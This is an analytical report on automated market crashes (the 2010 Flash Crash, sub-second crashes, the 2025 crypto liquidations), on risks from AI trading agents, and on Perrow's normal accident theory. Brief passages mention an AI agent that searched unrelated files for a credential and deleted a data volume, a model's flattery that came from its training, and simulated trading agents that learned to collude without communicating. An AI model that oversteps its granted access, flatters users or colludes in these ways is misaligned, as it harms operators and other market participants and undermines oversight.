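Suppose a fund wants to sell a large number of futures contracts whose value follows an index of share prices. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so each minute the fund's program sells contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. This assumes that a busier market can absorb more sales.

Fast trading firms buy many of these contracts, but they want to hold them only for seconds, so they resell them, often to one another. Every resale adds to the volume:

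S(t) = 0.09 × V(t−1)

V(t) = 10,000 + k × S(t)

S is the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, V is the total volume, and 10,000 is everyone else's ordinary trading. Each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale.

| Minute | Program sells, k = 5 | Program sells, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
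| 4 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 8,959 |

With k = 5, each extra contract sold leads to 0.45 more in the next minute, so the increases shrink and sales level off at about 1,640 a minute. With k = 15, each extra contract leads to 1.35 more, and sales keep growing until the fund has nothing left to sell or the market stops working. Sales no longer level off once k exceeds about 11.

The fund's program treats the extra volume as a sign that the market can absorb more contracts, although no new long-term buyer has entered. The fast traders' rule is also reasonable, since holding contracts in a falling market is risky. Neither owner can see k, because it depends on how everybody else is trading.

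### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. The S&P 500 share index was down 4.35% by 2:40 p.m. in New York and 8.58% a few minutes later, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010), the US regulators of shares and futures.

The main official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It was protecting itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company's only earlier sale of this size, which combined manual trading with programs that did take price and time into account,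 had taken more than five hours.

At first the market absorbed the contracts. Some buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure to the stock market. Fast traders also bought contracts and then began to sell them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the passage quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

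The E-mini had now fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause may have given buyers time to come back, although the low price was also a good reason to buy.

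Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their programs to pause after a very sharp price move so that staff could check whether the data were right. Each pause was a precaution, but so many programs paused together that hardly any buyers were left. Some orders were then filled at placeholder prices, such as one cent or $100,000, which firms had posted only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price.

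Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors, including some who had left standing orders to sell if a share fell below a set price. By 3:08, most prices were back near where they had been. The exchanges cancelled the trades that were at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices, but an investor whose shares had sold at half the 2:40 price still lost the money.

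### Was one seller to blame?

The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected to the regulators' account the day after it appeared. It said the fund company's order was a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order was being carried out. More than half of the contracts were sold while the price was rising.

The last point agrees with the regulators' figures, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The argument from volume is much weaker, because volume counts the same contract again each time fast traders pass it on. The regulators concluded from the crash that high volume does not reliably show how much the market can absorb.

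A better comparison is with the number of contracts short-term traders were prepared to hold. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on that day and the three days before it. The accounts that continually bought and sold without building up large positions never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them. During the fall, investors trading for longer than a few moments sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought. The fund company's 35,000 would account for that whole gap, but other investors also sold heavily, and some buyers might have stayed away if prices had not dropped. It seems fair to call the order the main trigger, but not unlawful or even especially unusual.

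Sources also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only offered contracts at a stated price and waited for buyers. Another study, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the program's orders were of this kind and half were orders to sell at whatever price was available.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether fast traders behaved differently during the crash. They took the 16 most active short-term accounts and measured how each second's change in their holdings was related to price changes. The relationship was about the same while prices collapsed as on the three previous days, but it changed for slower short-term traders.

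This counts against the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy. But their ordinary strategy can still push a falling price further down. On the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts did about 34% of the selling in which the seller accepted a buyer's waiting offer. They did 55% of such selling in the last 100 contracts before the best available offer dropped, which means they were quick to take the last good offers. Shortly before the pause on 6 May, they also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell significantly.

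Programs that were working as usual could still have made the crash worse. Their owners had designed them for a market where selling 75,000 contracts takes most of a day.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of *spoofing*, placing orders he intended to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao used a program that kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they were unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling pressure. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

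On the day of the crash, his false orders came to as much as $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of visible sell orders. The CFTC said these orders contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. This is plausible, but he had switched the program off by about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash following. His guilty plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not how much of the crash he caused.

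In this report's terms, Sarao's spoofing was an attack and the fund company's sale was an accident. Both could act on the same weakness, which was that many programs based their decisions on other programs' orders and trading volume.

### Thousands of crashes too short to see

Trading programs that can produce a crash in minutes may also produce smaller ones much faster. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves too fast for a person to react to. They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it met the same thresholds going up. They found 18,520 of these events, an average of at least a dozen per trading day. A journal published a revised version in 2013.

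For comparison, the researchers cite evidence that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in trouble. Events that lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. When the researchers included events shorter than about a second, the spread of sizes also stopped following the mathematical pattern that fits longer price moves. They took this as a sign that only machines were setting the price.

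They attribute this to crowding. In their model, N traders watch the last m price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. If 1,000 traders look back over 12 movements, there are 8,192 strategies and few traders share one. But programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple. If they look back over only three movements, there are 16 strategies, with about 60 traders using each. Traders with the same strategy buy or sell together without coordinating, and the price jumps. The typical size of price swings grows roughly with the square root of N in the uncrowded market and with N itself in the crowded one. With 100 times as many traders, the swings would be 10 times as large in the uncrowded market and 100 times as large in the crowded one.

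The model produces sudden crashes and recoveries, but this doesn't show that real crashes happen for the same reason. Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible and that testing them may require data on who made each trade.

### Other explanations for the sub-second crashes

A single large order could produce most of what Johnson and colleagues measured. Suppose the highest offer to buy a stock is $50.00 a share, for 100 shares, with small offers at lower prices down to $49.50. An order for the immediate sale of 2,000 shares uses up these offers one after another, so the price ticks down many times in a few milliseconds without any other program reacting.

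American order-routing rules may make this more common. A broker normally has to respect the best price on every exchange, but an intermarket sweep order lets a trader take many price levels on one exchange at once if the trader also sends orders for the best prices elsewhere. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined some of the most turbulent months in the same period and found that these orders started most of the very short crashes. They blamed the rules and the way trading is split among many exchanges.

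The newest follow-up, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), points to a shortage of waiting orders. It applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase does not reliably measure faster trading, because 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on one day, 28 January, during a rush of buying that hurt traders who had bet on falling prices.

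In both years, the gap between the best prices for buyers and sellers tended to widen before an event began. The largest jumps came with small amounts of trading, and events clustered just after the market opened and just after it closed, when fewer orders are waiting. This fits a market that briefly has too few waiting orders to absorb a new one. A chain of programs setting one another off would more likely have produced heavier trading. Henrichs and colleagues also report that single large orders triggered 60% of events in 2007 and 2008. They did not have the full record of waiting orders, so they don't rule out other causes.

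There is also evidence that fast traders often steady prices. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied extreme ten-second price moves using Nasdaq data that identified fast trading firms. On average, these firms bought when others were selling heavily and sold when others were buying. But when several shares had extreme moves at once, they traded on balance in the direction of the price move, adding to the pressure. Fast traders seem to reduce small shocks but may make the rarer, larger ones worse.

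These studies confirm that very short crashes happen often, but they are only weak evidence that machines reacting to one another cause most of them. The two explanations also overlap. Programs can make a market thin by cancelling their waiting orders when they detect a warning sign, which is itself a reaction to other programs. Records that identify each trader and include cancelled orders could show how often this happens.

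### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

In cryptocurrency markets, the feedback is easier to trace because exchanges publish much of the rule that drives it. A trader can put up $1,000 and borrow enough to control $10,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls by 10%, the trader loses the whole $1,000. To avoid a loss on the loan, the exchange's program automatically sells the position shortly before that point, which is called liquidation.

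Each forced sale pushes the price down a little and can bring the next trader to the limit. If every 1% fall leads to forced sales that lower the price by a further g%, then

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − g)

Each 1% fall in price triggers sales that lower it by a further g%. Bad news that would otherwise lower the price by 4% therefore lowers it by 8% when g is 0.5, and by 20% when g is 0.8. The value of g is high when many people have borrowed heavily and few buy orders are waiting. If it reaches 1, the fall stops only when the positions bought with borrowed money have been sold or new buyers arrive.

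On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 earlier that day to below $105,000, and some smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes. Over 24 hours, exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions belonging to more than 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. It was the largest liquidation event on record, and CoinGlass thought the true figure was probably higher because the biggest exchange, Binance, did not report every liquidation.

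The $19 billion is the total size of the positions, not the amount traders lost. If they had all borrowed nine dollars for every one of their own, their stakes would have been about $1.9 billion. Some of them may have been asleep when the program sold.

Two other automatic rules spread the damage. Binance accepted USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, as security for loans, and valued it at the price on its own exchange. That price fell to about 65 cents while USDe stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders who had put up USDe suddenly seemed to have much less security, so the program liquidated their positions too. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation for this and similar cases. It said the tokens lost their value after the market had reached its lowest point. If so, their fall made the harm worse but could not have started the crash.

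Some exchanges also ran short of buyers for the positions they were liquidating. Their programs then closed other traders' profitable positions, a last resort known as auto-deleveraging. This protects the exchange but can ruin a careful trader. Someone who has bet on one coin rising and another falling, so that gains on one roughly offset losses on the other, may have the profitable bet closed and be left with only the losing one.

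Unlike the Flash Crash, this crash began with real news, and prices did not return to their earlier level within half an hour. Some of the fall was probably a reasonable response to the tariff threat. Nobody can say exactly how much, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the liquidations.

### Warnings about AI trading agents

The programs in these crashes followed fixed rules, as far as the public accounts describe them. Language-model agents that trade on their own could form similar loops, but the main evidence so far comes from surveys, simulations and forecasts. Such agents have not caused any well-documented market crash.

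The Bank of England has examined this question repeatedly in 2026. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published in April, reported little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in a way that would put the whole system at risk. One main reason was that firms found these systems too hard to interpret and predict to use them for their most important decisions. The committee expected the risk to grow, possibly quickly. Its finding was about how much firms had adopted agents, so it is no reassurance about how agents would behave in a crisis.

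A survey of 196 British financial firms later in the year had similar results. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% were already using AI agents, but mostly to make recommendations to people. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents for actions such as executing trades or starting payments. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that 46% had agents that could act within set limits and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, so they could stay low even if a few very large traders handed most of their decisions to agents.

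The main worry is that agents which respond alike to the same prompts "could amplify volatility in stress", as Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech in June (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*).

This is the same common-cause problem as in the robotaxi fleets. Suppose 1,000 funds each have a 5% chance of selling after a certain kind of news. If they decide independently, about 50 sell, and more than 100 almost never do. If they all use one language model that interprets the news in the same way, usually none of them sells, but one time in 20 all 1,000 do. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, so testing one fund's agent would not reveal the difference. The agents can all sell at once without seeing one another's trades, and the falling price would then give other programs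 a reason to sell too.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's financial policy committee, warned in November that agents might also collude and make it harder to find somebody to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji saw something similar when they let trading programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, which raised their profits and made the market less liquid. Such a market would be more prone to short crashes, if Henrichs and colleagues are right about what causes them. But the programs were simple learners in a stylised market, so the result shows that collusion without communication is possible, not how likely it is on a real exchange.

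Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, gave language models the classic laboratory tests for herding, in which a trader must choose between private information and what others seem to be doing. The models followed the crowd less often than people had. This is encouraging about one cause of bubbles and panics, but it doesn't answer Breeden's point, because agents that ignore the crowd can still all sell at the same moment if they use the same model and read the same news.

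The Bank is running its own simulations with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In one project, agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. Breeden said the institutions were also considering whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Breeden added that having a person check every action was unlikely to be realistic.

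Better supervision inside each firm might not help, because a firm may have little reason to change an agent that works well for it. In a crash, an agent that sells first gets the best price, and other traders lose money as the price falls further. The Bank's committee noted that, for agents in general, firms may not consider harm such as sharper market movements when they decide what to deploy. The fund company in 2010 was in a similar position. It sold all its contracts within 20 minutes, as its program was supposed to do, and most of the disruption affected other people.

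## The argument that accidents in complex systems are inevitable

In the Flash Crash, most of the trading programs worked as their owners intended, and prices still collapsed. In 1984 the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and he thought the way a nuclear plant's parts fit together mattered more than its operators' mistakes.

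### Perrow's argument

Perrow calls a system *complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that its operators can't see or quickly understand. For example, in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another, trouble in the first can show up in the second. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown has obvious effects.

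*Tight coupling* means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is no slack in which to intervene. Operators can't delay a step, change the order or use a substitute. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, sorts whole industries by these two properties. Four of his examples are:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dam | Nuclear plant |
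| Loosely coupled | Assembly line | University |

When a dam breaks, everyone understands what happened but nobody can hold back the water. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but if a teacher falls ill, somebody else can take the class. Perrow's concern is with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its equipment, procedures and operators. In a complex system, small failures sometimes interact in ways nobody foresaw.
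2. Tight coupling lets the effects spread before people can understand and stop them.
3. Designers can't find and remove every dangerous combination beforehand.
4. Safety devices are parts too, so they add interactions of their own.
5. Therefore, over enough use, a complex and tightly coupled system will have some serious accidents.

Perrow calls these *system accidents*, or normal accidents. Despite the word "normal," he considers them rare, and says that far more accidents come from the failure of a single component, which people could have prevented.

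At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. During the accident, however, the instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do.

Nobody had tested for that combination, and engineers could not have tested for every one. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion possible combinations of four failed parts. Checking one a second would take an engineer about 1,300 years. Most combinations are harmless, and engineers can rule out large groups at once, but they can't be sure that every group they rule out is safe.

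The conclusion also depends on how the risk changes over time. If a plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − 0.99^n

which is 63% after 100 years. For ten such plants, it is 95% after only 30 years. But suppose people learn so quickly that the yearly chance halves every year. Then the chance that the plant ever has a serious accident is less than 2%, even if it runs forever. Perrow therefore needs the risk to stay above some minimum, or at least to fall slowly, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

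### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that Perrow defines his terms too poorly for readers to tell which accidents the theory covers. This vagueness matters most for the claim about unforeseen interactions, because testing it requires first deciding which systems are complex.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-authors add that Perrow's chart does not match the accident record (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). They point out that he puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. Mining ranks low on the chart but has always been dangerous. They also say he ranks dangerous factories, such as refineries and chemical plants,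 too low. This criticism is unfair because he lists chemical plants separately from factories, near nuclear plants.

Perrow had admitted that he might have judged some industries partly by how often they had accidents. If so, the argument is circular, because it uses accidents as evidence of the complexity that is supposed to explain them. Perrow later replied that the researchers Wolf and Berniker had found a workable way to measure both properties in petrochemical plants, and that their results supported him.

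Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, doubt that any result could refute the theory. A long safe record doesn't rule out a later accident, and whether an accident counts as "normal" can depend on where people draw the system's boundary. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because they think societies keep building dangerous systems as if it were false.

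Nobody can refute the claim that "there will be an accident some day". Researchers could test a narrower claim, that complex, tightly coupled plants have more system accidents per year than simpler plants making the same product. They would have to score each plant's design before looking at its accidents.

### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations with good safety records, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. Karl Weick soon joined them, and the group observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Their work challenges the claim that tight coupling leaves people no time to intervene, because well-prepared people may catch small failures before they combine.

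In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts reports the group's finding that in an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. On the carriers, a second crew member watched a colleague's work, and crews had twenty kinds of communication device so that a warning could get through. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), acknowledges that the researchers did not assume people are perfectly rational.

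Defenders of Perrow can reply that most of these organisations are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into separate sectors, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, conclude that the safety of such systems supports Perrow, since people made them safer by loosening the coupling. This reply doesn't apply to Diablo Canyon, which is the kind of plant Perrow had in mind. But one plant's record proves little, because even a plant with a 1% yearly risk of a serious accident has a 74% chance of running for 30 years without one.

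The research also has a selection problem, which Roberts concedes. Most studies start with organisations that already seem reliable. Careful training might explain their records, but researchers can't tell unless they also look at organisations that trained just as carefully and had accidents.

The sailor's authority to call off a landing works because an aircraft that abandons its landing at sea is almost always safe. At a crowded airport, Leveson and colleagues report, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Stopping a coding agent is usually as safe as calling off a carrier landing, but stopping a robotaxi on an elevated ring road is not, so letting anyone press stop suits only some automated systems.

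### Foresight and safety devices

People may not need to foresee every accident to limit the harm. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a ship, which can carry lifeboats without its owner knowing every way it might sink. This weakens Perrow's argument considerably, because designers can miss a dangerous combination and still prevent most of the harm. Not every accident allows this kind of protection, though. A backup that survives any mistaken deletion lets people recover their data, but there is no equivalent for a pedestrian whom a car has already hit.

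The sociologist John Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a disaster* that some accidents are unforeseeable because even good engineering knowledge is incomplete, so a technology can fail without anyone having made an error. He calls such a failure an *epistemic accident*. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost part of its fuselage in flight in 1988. The official investigation, however, blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing damage to the aircraft.

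Several failures illustrate Perrow's claim about safety devices. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, operators were testing a new safety system when the reactor exploded. A more recent example is AWS's second Enactor, which was there only for reliability. The psychologist James Reason noted that layers of defence can also do subtler harm by making a system opaque to the people controlling it.

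Dulac and colleagues accept much of this, but say that Perrow treats backups and duplicate parts as the only way to make a system safer. An engineer can also simplify the system by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one, removing an unnecessary connection, or giving two cables different plugs so that nobody can swap them.

Perrow's warning applies much more strongly to safety devices that can act on the system by themselves, because their failure can start an accident, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX. If Railway's 48-hour undo period fails, the customer is no worse off than without one, unless they took risks because they trusted it.

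### Aviation's falling accident rate

Aviation is the hardest case for Perrow's argument because its accident rate has fallen for decades. An airliner has a huge number of parts and little slack in flight. If new combinations of failures kept appearing at a steady rate, the tens of millions of flights airlines make each year should produce a steady stream of system accidents.

Perrow acknowledges the improvement, but says aviation achieved it partly by becoming less complex and less tightly coupled. Jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and separation rules gave controllers more slack. This is plausible, but the argument becomes circular again if every industry that proves safe is then judged not to have been complex. Perrow also predicted, around 2001, that the growth of air travel would guarantee catastrophic accidents every month, but in 2017 nobody died in a crash of a commercial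 passenger jet.

Downer gives a better reply in *Rational Accidents*. He agrees that jetliners are extraordinarily reliable but argues that other industries can't easily copy the practices that made them so. Aircraft manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from an enormous number of flights, including the ones that crash. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), he contrasts jetliners with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to provide that much experience.

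Language models fall between reactors and aircraft. Their developers can learn from millions of uses a day, which reactor builders could never do. But developers also replace a model within months, and what they learned about the old one may not hold for the new one. If Downer is right, aviation's record shows that people can greatly reduce the risk of a complex system when they have a stable design and a long time to study it.

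### Leveson's alternative

Perrow describes accidents as combinations of failures. Leveson thinks this is too narrow, because parts can cause an accident even when they all work correctly. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander this way. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief signal, which was normal. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines too early.

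In Leveson's model, accidents happen when nothing effectively keeps the parts of a system within safe limits. An analyst applies it roughly as follows:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a crash on landing.
2. State the constraints that would prevent them. The lander's engines must keep running until it is on the ground.
3. Work out who or what enforces each constraint, from software up to managers and regulators.
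4. Check what each of these controllers believes about the system, and whether it gets the feedback it needs to correct a false belief.

The lander's software wrongly registered that the lander was on the ground. A person can also be wrong about the state of a system, as the director of Michigan's agency was when she thought MiDAS was working.

The model also explains how a safe system can become unsafe without anyone breaking it, as Waymo's did when its fleet grew too large for its rule on dark traffic lights.

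Dulac and colleagues say Perrow's pessimism would be justified if people could only make parts more reliable, duplicate them or put barriers between them. Controlling how parts behave gives designers more options. But Leveson's model has a weakness much like the one critics find in Perrow's. After any accident, an analyst can name a constraint that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether organisations that list their constraints beforehand have fewer accidents than similar ones that don't. Leveson and colleagues report using the method on several real projects, including NASA's plans for returning to the Moon. In their simulations, rushing development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because it caused so much rework. This result is useful to a manager, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the method prevents.

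### Hidden faults and hindsight

The physician Richard Cook makes a related argument in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He writes that complex systems always contain faults, because removing them all would cost too much and new ones keep appearing. The systems keep running because they have backups and people work around the problems. A disaster requires several faults to combine, so Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to name one as the root cause.

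The CrowdStrike crash partly supports Cook's argument, since the miscounted inputs did no harm until several other conditions were also present. But Cook overstates the point, because correcting the count alone would have prevented the crash, and it was much easier to correct than most of the other contributing causes. Investigators can reasonably give such a fault special attention as long as they also examine the other causes.

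His warning about hindsight is harder to dispute. Once people know that an accident happened, the early signs look more obvious than they were. On the morning of the failure, Knight's staff ignored 97 emails that mentioned a disabled program. To judge them fairly, an investigator would have to know how many similar emails they received on mornings when nothing went wrong. Perrow complains that investigators rarely make this comparison. They blame two suspicious conditions at a damaged plant without checking how many undamaged plants have the same two.

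Cook also thinks an identical accident is very unlikely to happen again, because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing. That may be true of a single hospital, but it is doubtful for AI agents, because thousands of companies use the same model with similar tools and credentials. A combination of faults that has disappeared at one company may still exist at many others.

### Normal accidents in AI

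Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems fit Perrow's description better than nuclear plants do. Trained networks are opaque, and AI often acts too quickly for a person to stop it. Automatic monitors and fail-safes add parts that can themselves fail. Competition makes these problems worse, because companies and armies that slow down to be safe may lose to those that don't. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combine Perrow's theory with high-reliability research in a framework for assessing the risks of AI applications.

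Maas also notes that AI may produce few useful near misses. When two aircraft pass too close together, everyone can see that they nearly collided. It is much less clear what a near miss looks like in a neural network, so operators may get little warning before a serious failure.

However, an opaque model can be part of a loosely coupled system. A language model that drafts letters for a clerk to check is as hard to explain as one that controls a database, but the clerk can take all day over each one. Maas makes an exception for such cases, and suggests that the risks may be manageable where human institutions carry out a program's decisions slowly. But the delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the decisions. With MiDAS, the slow process of collecting debts and hearing appeals gave Michigan's agency months to notice the mistakes, and the agency did not use that time.

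So far, the clearest normal accidents in computing have happened in ordinary automation, such as the systems behind the AWS and Microsoft outages. Maas gives good reasons to expect similar accidents with AI agents as people connect them to one another, but the forecast is based on how the systems work rather than on a record of such accidents.

### Are most AI failures system failures?

Many engineers who run AI products make a claim similar to Perrow's. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, writes that most real-world AI failures start outside the model, in data pipelines, servers, routing and operating procedures. He says analyses across the industry support this, but he cites none and gives no count.

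His formula, which defines reliability as model quality multiplied by system integrity, doesn't support the claim either. If each factor is 0.9, reliability is 0.81, and perfecting either one raises it to 0.9. The two factors are interchangeable in the formula, so it gives no reason to think that one causes more failures than the other.

A count would depend heavily on how people classify failures with several causes. Suppose that of 100 AI incidents, the model alone caused 20, the surrounding system alone caused 30, and both contributed to 50. The surrounding system then played a part in 80% of the incidents and the model in 70%, so "most AI failures are system failures" and "most AI failures are model failures" would both be true. The PocketOS failure had both causes, since the model deleted the volume and the surrounding system allowed it.

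Most of the faults behind Claude's decline in 2025 were in the software around the model, while GPT-4o's flattery came from training. There are too few well-documented cases to show which kind of failure is more common. Vardhan's advice to check the surrounding system before retraining the model may still be good even if most failures begin in the model, because a routing error is usually quicker to find and fix than a flaw in a model's training.

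### Testing the theories on three failures

The Microsoft outage of November 2026 fits Perrow's description well. An old defect combined with three other conditions in a way nobody had expected, and automatic rerouting spread the failure before engineers understood it. But even this outage wasn't inevitable, because Microsoft could have run more of its load tests on its newer machines. By Leveson's reasoning, it could also have limited the traffic that automatic rerouting sent to the surviving servers, even without knowing about the defect.

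PocketOS's deletion looks more like an ordinary missing safeguard. It was tightly coupled but not very complex, involving only an agent, a powerful token and a command with no undo. Railway already offered an undo period on its website, so it knew that customers sometimes delete things by mistake. Defenders of Perrow might point out that nobody expected an agent to search unrelated files for a token, but guarding against mistaken deletions didn't require anyone to expect that.

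Knight's failure only partly fits Perrow's theory. Several small faults combined in a way that staff could not understand in time, and their attempted repair made things worse, much as at Three Mile Island. But the trading account's limit also could not block any orders. Perrow's theory helps explain why the staff were confused, but the missing control better explains why their confusion cost over $450 million.

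### What "inevitable" can mean for policy

If a system's yearly risk of a serious accident stays above some minimum greater than zero, it will almost certainly have one eventually. We can't predict from this when an accident will happen, and any particular accident may still have been avoidable. An operator who left out a cheap safeguard can't excuse the result by citing Perrow, who attributed most accidents to preventable failures and wanted the companies that take risks to pay more of the cost.

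An inevitable accident doesn't have to become a catastrophe. The gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984 killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, according to Perrow. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because of factors such as the wind, the distance to the nearest houses and the warning people received. Governments can reduce the harm from such accidents by keeping dangerous plants away from towns.

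For most automated systems, accepting Perrow's conclusion means preparing for accidents as well as trying to prevent them. A company can keep backups that its agents can't reach, and divide a service so that a failure in one part doesn't spread to the others. These precautions are worthwhile even if Perrow is wrong, because the company doesn't know which accidents it has failed to foresee.

Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, writes that governments and businesses can always do more to prevent accidents, but that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist". For these systems, whose worst accident nobody could accept, a low yearly risk may not be good enough. He proposes redesigning them, making them smaller or shutting them down.

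Deciding which systems these are is difficult. Closing one would also deprive people of what it provides, and they might replace it with something worse. Dulac and colleagues say that engineers can help estimate a risk, but that how much risk is acceptable is partly a moral and political question. Perrow mentions that Canada's reactors are reportedly safer than American ones but much less efficient. An engineer can estimate both differences, but the people who pay for the electricity and live near the reactors may disagree about which matters more.

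## What the records of incidents show and cannot show

To estimate how often a system will fail, engineers usually start with a record of past failures. For AI, most of that record is in a few public databases that rely heavily on news reports. People often cite the growing totals in these databases as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

### How an event gets into a database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to its founder's talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), but several reports often describe the same incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors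 forward articles they happen to read.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also has human editors, but its scope is wider. It can include a public dispute about an algorithm even if nobody lost anything.

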